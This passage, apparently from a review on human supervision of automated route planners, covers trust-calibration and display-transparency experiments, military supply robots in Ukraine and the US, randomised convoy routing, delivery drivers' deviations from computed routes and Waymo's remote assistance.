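Another approach is to warn people when they trust the planner too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in a similar vehicle task. All participants used both a simpler and a fuller display, but only one group received feedback on their trust. When someone in that group showed inappropriate trust, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully.

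The fuller display improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of the fuller display. It may have made people more willing to check, but it did not show them what to look for, so in terms of the inequality, it did not raise the chance that a check would find the error. A specific message such as "Check whether the rain on Route B is included" might have worked better than a general instruction to be careful, but software able to detect this omission could often correct it.

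*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* proposes a related method, in which software tracks when a person relies on the machine and when they do the task by hand. It prompts them only if these choices suggest too much or too little trust, which avoids constantly filling the screen with explanations. However, the 2025 result shows that a prompt triggered by misplaced trust does not necessarily improve decisions.

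This feedback would also be hard to generate in a convoy, because the software needs a good estimate of how often the planner is right before it can warn supervisors that they trust the planner too much. That estimate is as hard to get here as it is for checking confidence labels.

### When a human adviser and a tool disagree

Supervisors often hear from people as well as software, and the two may recommend different routes. Lyons and Stokes studied this conflict in *Human-Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011). *Leading the Convoy* used their method to compare civilians with soldiers. In a simulation called Convoy Leader, participants had to choose the best of three routes for a convoy. An automated tool recommended one, a human adviser recommended another, and neither recommended the third. The researchers counted choosing the third as relying on one's own judgement.

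The civilians were 126 undergraduates with an average age of 19. The military participants were 29 special operations personnel, with an average age of 38, who were attending an education programme at a US Army base.

| Measure | Civilians | Special operations personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the route nobody recommended | Less often | More often (p = 0.011) |
| Followed the automated tool | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | No significant difference |
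| Followed the human adviser | No significant difference (p = 0.7) | No significant difference |
| Perceived risk | 4.52 | 3.14 |
| Workload (of 100) | 46 | 32 |

The special operations personnel were more likely to reject both recommendations. They also saw less risk in the situation and found the task less demanding. The difference in route choice only just met the researchers' threshold of 0.0125, which they had made stricter because they were running three tests. (They print the overall chi-square statistic as 0.028, which is probably the p-value, since a chi-square that small would mean the groups hardly differed.)

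With only 29 people in the military group, the experiment could easily have missed other differences. The result for the automated tool is compatible with a gap of up to 16 percentage points between the groups in this sample, so it does not show that soldiers and students trust such tools equally.

Experience may explain the soldiers' independence. If they could evaluate the routes more quickly and accurately, their own checks would take less effort and be more useful. But the groups also differed in age by almost 20 years, and people who see less risk may be more willing to trust their own judgement, whether or not it is good. The study measured whom participants relied on but did not test whether the soldiers made better choices.

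If experienced supervisors reject advice because they notice things the planner misses, a display should make it easy for them to enter what they know. But if they reject it because they are overconfident, the same display would help them justify worse routes. In the truck-dispatching experiment, participants who said they were more familiar with such work tended to get worse results, which is a reason not to assume that experienced supervisors are noticing something the planner missed.

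### When more information does not help

In a 2016 experiment on military command, more information did not lead to faster results, even though all of it was relevant. Twenty-four civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory sent four platoons to capture targets hidden on a 14-by-14 grid. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and participants received one, five or nine reports of its position. Each report had a 50 percent chance of being right, and wrong reports were always off by one square, horizontally or vertically.

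Several reports together could reveal the target's exact position. If one put it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8, the only square next to both. A computer model that perfectly combined the reports captured targets much faster when it had more reports. Participants were no faster with more reports. They took an average of 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They could not combine the reports while also directing platoons to earlier targets.

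In a second experiment, 28 pairs of students divided the work. One student read the reports and marked likely positions, and the other moved the platoons. Some pairs saw only the information for their own roles, while others also saw their partner's. Sharing all the information did not significantly change capture times. Students who saw everything gave lower average ratings for their own situation awareness (3.04 out of 4, compared with 3.32) and for trust in their partner (3.42 compared with 3.76). Seeing a partner's information may have given students more opportunities to second-guess their partners.

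The reports in this experiment came from two sources, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when the display labelled the sources correctly and 13.2 seconds with no labels. When the labels were swapped, they took 17.0 seconds, significantly longer than in either of the other conditions. A route display that labels a poor informant as reliable could likewise do more harm than one with no reliability labels.

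No software recommended where to send the platoons, so the study did not test whether supervisors accept or reject advice. The computer model combined the reports into a likely position. A route planner could do the same and give that position to the supervisor, who would then need only the reports that could change it.

### What the 2026 aviation report found

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, concluded that transparent displays raised workload and recommended leaving them off by default in demanding phases of flight. They studied 24 qualified army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. The aviators were more experienced than the students in most of the vehicle experiments, but the task was very different.

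The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload from the combination of jobs under way, and could take over a job when the estimate rose too high. One display had only switches showing which jobs the software was doing. The transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for taking over. In half of the ten-minute sessions, the software suggested a takeover and the aviator decided. In the other half, it took over or handed back jobs automatically.

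The finding about workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures. Most of them did not differ significantly between the displays, including the aviators' own workload ratings. The figures below average the two kinds of takeover:

| Measure | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during task (of 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
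| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65 | 67 |
| Understanding the situation (of 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next (of 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score were the only workload measures that individually differed significantly. Vogl and colleagues write that the panel made both worse, but their reported values show the opposite. They reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. On that scale, efficiency is −0.63 without the panel and −0.80 with it, which means performance was better with the panel. Either they described the scoring incorrectly or they interpreted the result backwards.

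The situation awareness results have a similar problem. According to the text, understanding and prediction were both better without the panel. The printed scores also show better understanding without the panel, but much better prediction with it. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the report is weak evidence that transparency raises workload, even in a cockpit.

The study would be even weaker evidence about route approval, because the panel explained why the software might take over a job, not why one road was safer than another. Reading it could not reveal an error in a recommended route. But the study gives a good reason to test displays on people who, unlike the participants in the vehicle experiments, are busy with other tasks.

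Whether the software asked before taking over had a clearer effect. When it took over fuel management without asking, the aviators' time spent looking at that task averaged 26 percent, compared with 13 percent when they could decide whether to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a sign of lower trust, although trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. The aviators may also have kept watching because the software could hand the task back without warning. A convoy supervisor whose planner can change the route without approval would have a similar reason to keep checking the map.

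### Why detail helps in some tasks and not in others

The value of extra detail depends partly on whether it helps supervisors find the planner's mistakes. Suppose a planner is wrong 10 percent of the time and a bad route causes a 60-minute delay. A line on the display that raises supervisors' chance of finding an error from 50 to 80 percent saves an average of 1.8 minutes per recommendation, before counting the time to read it. If the line instead reassures supervisors so much that they find only 40 percent of errors, it adds an average of 0.6 minutes.

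This could explain why similar-looking displays have had different effects. In the base-defence experiments, people could easily compare a stated assumption with the intelligence messages, but to find a mistake in the vehicle task's bar charts, they had to compare several numbers and symbols with the map. In Wright and colleagues' first convoy experiment, people who saw report times as well as reasons accepted more bad detours than people who saw only the reasons, even though the times were relevant.

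More transparency can also speed up decisions. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* cites evidence that more transparency helped people judge proposed plans faster in a joint helicopter and drone mission.

Detail may also be easier to use when it comes with a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the amount of information and the presence of a recommendation separately. Extra information improved decisions only when people also had a recommendation, even though those without one seemed to examine the information more closely. The researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation. A supervisor with a recommendation has a specific claim to test, while one with only the raw information has to build a plan from it, as the participants hunting for targets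 in the 2016 experiment did.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. With less time, accuracy fell and workload rose. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, but did not offset the harm from time pressure. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, a supervisor with 12 seconds can't complete it, however clear the display is. The planner could help by sending its recommendation earlier or by first showing the fact most likely to reverse it.

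Display clutter matters more when the supervisor has other things to watch. To find out whether a fuller display is worthwhile for a convoy, researchers would have to count the hostile figures supervisors miss on the cameras as well as the bad routes they accept.

People also need practice to use detail well. In the second experiment on choosing displays, the fuller display had no detectable advantage over the simpler one among people who used them in their first block of 50 missions, but it led to better sensitivity and faster decisions among those who used them in their third. These comparisons involved different people, but they suggest participants were still learning which parts of the display to read. A short trial with new users could therefore lead an army to reject a fuller display that would have helped them with more practice.

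## Supervised routing in military supply and commercial delivery

In most experiments so far, software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. Few of the systems in use by armies and delivery companies work quite this way. Some supply robots follow a road chosen before the mission, and the software decides only how to drive along it. Parcel companies compute the order of stops, but the driver can depart from it. With some driverless taxis, a remote worker suggests a path and the software decides whether to take it.

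### Supply robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. That total does not separate robots that drove themselves from those that soldiers steered remotely.

In late November, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported that one robot had covered almost 20 kilometres along a route scanned in advance, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. This is almost certainly the mission that the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard had announced a month earlier. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) explains how people and software divided the work:

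1. Before the mission, a separate system travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, a laser sensor, to build a 3D model of the terrain.
2. During the mission, the robot's cameras picked out the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose each manoeuvre.
3. The operator could adjust the route and set a speed for each section.
4. The operator took over the driving when necessary.

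The software drove 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route, and the operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres. The operator took over at a patch of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which cites a radio interview with the battalion's commander, Andrii Kopach.

So the software handled the steering, and the route was set before the robot left. Neither Militarnyi nor InternetUA mentions software that compared several routes and recommended one, and neither describes the robot operator's screen. The operator can change the route and speeds, so there must be some way to enter them, but that doesn't establish whether the screen shows threats, reasons for a route or alternatives. Militarnyi mentions live video on an operator's screen, but for a different vehicle, a converted armoured carrier.

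Kopach describes the operator's new role as a dispatcher's rather than a driver's, and wants one operator to supervise several robots. Whether that is practical depends on how often the robots need help. If each of four robots needs a driver 7 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need one at once about 3 percent of the time. However, the 93 percent figure behind that estimate came from a single route that someone had already scanned, and InternetUA also reports that the software can handle only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes because of difficult terrain and barriers. If that means the software can do a quarter of the driving on each route, then even with only two robots, both will need a driver at once more than half the time.

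The scan can also be out of date. The 3D model does not include a shell crater or fallen tree that appeared after the scan, although the cameras may still detect it. A mine buried since then may not show up in either, so the crew has good reason to spend its freed attention on mines. In the convoy experiments, researchers counted the threats that people missed on the camera feeds. The Ukrainian accounts include no such count, so they show that the crew had time to look for threats but not that it found more of them.

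A second Ukrainian unit, the Achilles brigade, used self-driving robots on a combat mission in late August. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) relies on information from the manufacturer, TENCORE, which calls the mission the world's first of its kind. The route took 17 hours. Off the road, the robot searches for a path or other vehicles' tracks and assesses whether it can get through. Fixed rules determine what it does if it can't. The software assesses an obstacle's size and nature without needing to identify it, and uses a thermal camera to do this at night.

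That checks whether the ground is passable, but the account mentions no check on whether the enemy is watching it. For example, another vehicle's tracks are good evidence that a vehicle can cross a field, but an enemy can see them too and may have mined them since. TENCORE is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, a radio link or satellite positioning, and says that most of the missions its customers ask for require this. If the link is lost, nobody can approve a detour, so the supervisor has to set limits before departure on where the robot may go. Militarnyi doesn't describe a display for this system.

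### American purchases and trials

The US Marine Corps bought its first autonomous ground vehicles in June 2026. Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, reports that Overland AI, a Seattle company, will deliver about a dozen within about nine months. Its chief executive, Byron Boots, named resupply and reconnaissance as uses. The first job will be carrying supplies to the other vehicles in a mobile counter-drone unit. Boots would not confirm the vehicles' model or capabilities, and Seck does not describe how a Marine would see or approve a route.

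The Army is using both AI and robot boats for logistics in the Pacific, *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Hlad, 2026) reported in June. This does not necessarily mean that officers are approving AI-planned courses for the boats, since an army could use AI to forecast how much fuel an island needs while a sailor plots the boat's course by hand. The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of operations, according to *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026). A decision at that scale may be about which port to stock rather than which channel to sail.

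The best-documented American case, which is also the safest, is a competition for self-driving vehicles on military bases. The Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched it in May 2026 with up to $30 million in prizes. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that five companies or partnerships reached testing at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. At Fort Benning, human drivers first map corridors that officials have approved, which exclude the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. Safety drivers stay on board during testing, and vehicles would run empty only after that.

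Here officials have made the most important routing decisions before any vehicle moves, so a supervisor who sees a vehicle at the ammunition point knows at once that something is wrong, without having to judge the reasons for the route. The same method would work badly in a war because the list of safe roads would be out of date within days.

This is also the only one of these military cases with a published description of the supervisor's screen, which comes from the seller, Forterra, one of the companies at Fort Benning. Forterra says its system gives commanders a live map and dashboard of every vehicle and lets them adjust parameters to suit the base. Soldiers would request rides through an app. The description, as Nieberg relays it, doesn't include reasons for a route, rejected alternatives or doubts about the data. On a base with few approved corridors and no enemy, a supervisor may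 not need this information.

Conditions will be harder at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, where the Army plans to test supply robots for the Arctic (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

### Has the US military started randomising its routes?

In wartime, an enemy can learn which corridors are approved and which roads have been scanned. One remedy is to choose routes partly by chance. In September 2026, Daws (2026), in *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, described US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, as already doing this.

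The original statement is more modest. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports that General Randall Reed, the command's head, told a conference on 22 September that "AI allows us to randomize routes" under constant ambush and poor communications. Reed also wanted to move from predictable routing to "randomized push logistics". Push logistics means sending supplies based on a forecast instead of waiting for a unit to ask. The reported remarks are evidence of an aim rather than a deployment, because Reed did not name a system, give a date or describe a display in them.

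The command has described other kinds of tools in more detail. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that its data specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. One summarises the past day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Another picks out diplomatic cables that matter for transport, such as those on overflight restrictions. Neither tool chooses a route, but the second could affect one. If it missed a cable closing a country's airspace, a planner that relied on it could plan a route through that airspace, and the route would not look wrong. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) had also reported that the command was using AI to generate logistics options.

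### Why a random route is hard to check

Even as an aim, randomised routing raises a problem for supervisors, which an invented example can show. A convoy makes the same trip every day by the main road, A, which takes 40 minutes, or the detour, B, which takes 55. The enemy can watch only one road a day. An ambush on A does harm equivalent to 120 minutes of delay, and one on B, where there is more cover, does twice as much. If x is the share of days on which the convoy takes A, the enemy's best choice costs the convoy an average of:

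travel time + the larger of 120x and 240(1 − x)

The total is lowest when the two figures in the second part are equal, which happens when x is two-thirds. The table assumes that the enemy learns each policy and responds as well as it can:

| Policy | Average travel time (min) | Average harm from ambush (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Always B | 55 | 240 | 295 |
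| A, A, B in a fixed cycle | 45 | 160 | 205 |
| A on two days in three, at random | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| The same, but supervisor changes half the B days to A | 42.5 | 100 | 142.5 |

The fixed cycle uses the roads in the same proportions as the random policy but does much worse, because the enemy always knows which road is next.

Suppose the planner recommends B one morning, and the supervisor asks why the convoy isn't taking A. The true answer is that a random draw selected B. A contrastive explanation wouldn't help, because B is slower and no report has made A more dangerous than it was yesterday. Refusing B half the time halves the benefit of randomising compared with always taking A, as the last row shows. Yet each refusal will look wise, because it saves 15 minutes and the convoy usually arrives safely. The damage comes from the pattern of refusals, which the enemy may notice before the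 supervisor does.

Faults in the randomised planner are also harder to spot. A supervisor has reason to be suspicious when an ordinary planner recommends a slow road for no visible reason, but the randomised planner is supposed to do that on one day in three. If a fault makes it recommend B every day, the first three days are weak evidence, because a working planner would recommend B three days in a row once in 27 times. If the fault is smaller, such as recommending B half the time instead of a third, a checker who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would need about 50 missions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

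Although the enemy must not be able to predict the route, the software could make its random draw the night before and show the supervisor the whole route hours ahead. The supervisor could also check before the draw that every road on the list is acceptable. A sample display might read, "B, chosen at random from 2 approved roads. 15 minutes slower than A. No new reports on either." If a bridge on the chosen road then fails, the supervisor should remove that road and have the software draw again from the rest, rather than choose a replacement personally. An auditor could later compare how often each road was drawn with its intended share.

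Randomising also needs enough roads to choose from. If the roads are equally dangerous and the enemy can watch only one, it will guess right half the time with two roads and a tenth of the time with ten. A robot that needs a scanned road can choose only among those already scanned, and the enemy may learn which ones they are by watching the scanning vehicle. An enemy can also shorten the list by planting a false report of bombs on B, which would leave A as the only approved road and make the convoy predictable again. Reed warned in the same talk that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

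### Delivery drivers and computed routes

Parcel companies, by contrast, have deliberately made routes more predictable. UPS's ORION system computes a route for each driver every day. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes its use by 55,000 drivers in the United States. The paper puts the cost of building and introducing it at more than $295 million and the expected savings at $300 million to $400 million a year. ORION looks for short routes but also keeps each route reasonably consistent from day to day.

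Consistency makes the advice easier to check. A driver who visits the same streets in roughly the same order notices when a stop is out of place. If the software rearranged the whole day to save half a mile, the driver would have to study a new list every morning and could not easily tell an improvement from a mistake. UPS also worked hard to persuade drivers and managers to accept the system. The savings are for the whole programme, so they don't show how often drivers departed from their routes or whether doing so helped.

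Drivers had some very simple knowledge that the software lacked. ORION originally gave the order of stops. In 2018, UPS announced a navigation tool that added turn-by-turn directions, including directions to loading docks that are not visible from the street. A correct address can still lead a van to the wrong side of a building. An experienced driver goes to the right side without thinking, but the computer's record may make this look like a failure to follow instructions.

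Amazon has published the largest public set of real delivery routes. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, by Merchán, Arora and colleagues, describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used them in a competition to predict the order in which good drivers would visit the stops, rather than find the shortest route. The organisers reasoned that experienced drivers know where they can park, which roads are awkward, when traffic is bad and which stops go well together.

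Part of the competition's score measured how far the entrant's order strayed from the driver's. Number the n stops in the order the driver made them, and write down those numbers in the order the entrant proposed. The deviation is:

deviation = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × Σ (|difference between neighbouring numbers| − 1)

If the driver went 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the software proposed 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the differences are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the deviation is 2/20 × 2, or 0.2. A perfect match scores zero, but so does the reversed route, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, because the same stops are still next to each other. The measure therefore captures which stops belong together better than when to make them. A driver who ran the route backwards could miss every morning delivery and still score zero.

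The Amazon data, often discussed as evidence that drivers override computed routes, can't show how often this happens because they record the order that drivers followed but not the order that the software proposed. When a route is longer than the shortest one, either the driver or the company may have chosen it. Cook, Held and Helsgaun, who won the competition, list other causes in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, including how the warehouse sorts parcels and how workers load the van. Their program learned rules from past routes and then searched for a short route that broke as few of them as possible. Such a program can reproduce a good habit without anyone knowing the reason for it, and would continue to do so after the reason no longer applied.

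Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach with a neural network in *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery*. They write that drivers frequently deviate from planned routes because they know the roads, the kerbside and when customers are in. Their network raised accuracy in predicting the first four stops from about 20 percent to 31 percent. Most of the predictions were still wrong, so much of what drivers do remains hard to infer from such data.

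Dispatchers have received less attention. In *Vehicle Routing by Learning from Historical Solutions*, Canoy and Guns (2019) had software learn from human planners' past plans so that it would follow their preferences while also minimising distance. This saves dispatchers from making the same corrections repeatedly, but it doesn't establish whether the planners' preferences were good.

Researchers need data on both the advice and the result to find out when departing from advice helps. A warehouse study comes closer to providing this than the routing research does. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers at Alibaba departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this slowed packing overall. They distinguished cases where the worker had information the software lacked from cases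 where the instruction was too awkward to follow. In a randomised trial, they had the software predict when packers would switch to a larger box and adjust its instructions accordingly. For packages with adjusted instructions, the rate of switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

The distinction applies to drivers who depart from a planned route. If a driver skips a street because of a funeral, the planner lacks that information and the software should be updated with it. But a driver may also reorder ten stops because the list is too fiddly to follow on a small screen. That driver has no better information than the planner and needs a simpler list. A log that records only "driver departed from route" doesn't show which of these happened.

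Comparing days when drivers follow the computed route with days when they don't also fails to show whether leaving the route saves time. Suppose drivers leave it mostly on days with road closures, and those days take 8.5 hours, against 8 hours for ordinary days. Leaving the route would appear to waste half an hour. But if following it through the closures would have taken 9 hours, the drivers saved half an hour. A fair test would randomly vary the advice on similar days.

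Skilled drivers may also gain less from advice. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examined taxi drivers whose software suggested routes where they were likely to find passengers. Only the less skilled drivers became more productive, presumably because the skilled drivers already knew where to look. This narrowed the productivity gap between the two groups by 14 percent. Finding passengers differs from delivering parcels, but the result fits the idea that route advice partly replaces local knowledge. If so, a company that judged its system by its best drivers would underestimate the system's benefit.

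### Remote staff who advise driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis have no driver to supply local knowledge, so their operators employ people to help remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, describes its system in *Fleet response* (2024). When a car meets a confusing situation, such as cones across part of a road, it can send a request to a remote worker. The worker sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected.

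The worker can then influence the car's path in three ways. The mildest is to supply a fact, such as that a lane is closed. The worker can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The software evaluates the suggestion and stays in control of the driving.

Here the person proposes and the planner can refuse, which reverses the roles in the convoy experiments. The division makes sense because the car can react to a pedestrian within a fraction of a second, while the remote worker sees the street through a delayed video link. But the person may be better at interpreting a police officer's gesture or recognizing that a row of cones has blown over.

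The four possible outcomes of advice still apply, but here the software accepts or rejects a person's advice. In March 2024, the news site 9to5Google reported that a Waymo car in San Francisco had run a red light that January after a remote worker gave it a mistaken instruction. The software incorrectly accepted the instruction, which shows that a final check by software can also fail. Software can't easily check a person's interpretation of a scene if it asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene itself.

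Waymo's account is also a rare public description of what a remote worker sees. The worker starts from a question about a particular spot rather than the finished recommendation a route display gives. Convoy-planning software could use the same method. Instead of requesting approval for a detour, it could display the question "Is the bomb at checkpoint 4 still there?" and work out the route from the answer. A supervisor who had just heard from headquarters could answer immediately. But the method works only for uncertainties the software can detect, so the supervisor would not be asked about a bomb that nobody had reported.

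### Feedback, losses and enemies

Delivery drivers quickly learn whether a routing decision was right. A driver who ignores the computed order and finds a dock closed knows within minutes, and may make more than a hundred stops the same day. A convoy supervisor who takes a detour often never finds out whether the main road was safe. A supervisor's habits may therefore have passed only a few tests, far fewer than a skilled parcel driver's have.

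Armies could make up for some of this by pooling their records. InternetUA reports that ground robots on active parts of the Ukrainian front usually last only three or four missions, which suggests a loss rate of roughly 25 to 33 percent per mission. An army would need about 1,250 missions with each of two routing methods to tell a 25 percent loss rate from a 30 percent one. No single operator could learn that from experience, but a force that runs 25,000 missions a month could collect the data in days. It would have to record which route the software recommended, which one the robot took and what happened.

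The consequences of a routing mistake vary widely within military supply. A convoy that takes the wrong road may lose its crew, while the loss of a supply robot is less serious, though still worse than a late commercial parcel. In the earlier route example, one percentage point of risk was worth 10 minutes. At that weight, a planner would add more than four hours of driving to avoid a 25 percent chance of loss. That might be right for a truck with soldiers in it, but it would make no sense for a robot that is carrying ammunition a unit needs tonight and will probably be destroyed within the week anyway. A planner used for both needs a different weight for each, and the supervisor needs to see which one is in use.

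An enemy also changes the value of local knowledge. A delivery driver can use a good short cut for years, but a military supply driver can use one only until the enemy notices the tracks. Software that learns from experienced drivers, as the Amazon entrants' programs did, would be useful to an army for facts about the ground, such as which fords flood and which bridges are weak. If it also learned the drivers' favourite roads, it would make the army's routes easier for the enemy to predict.
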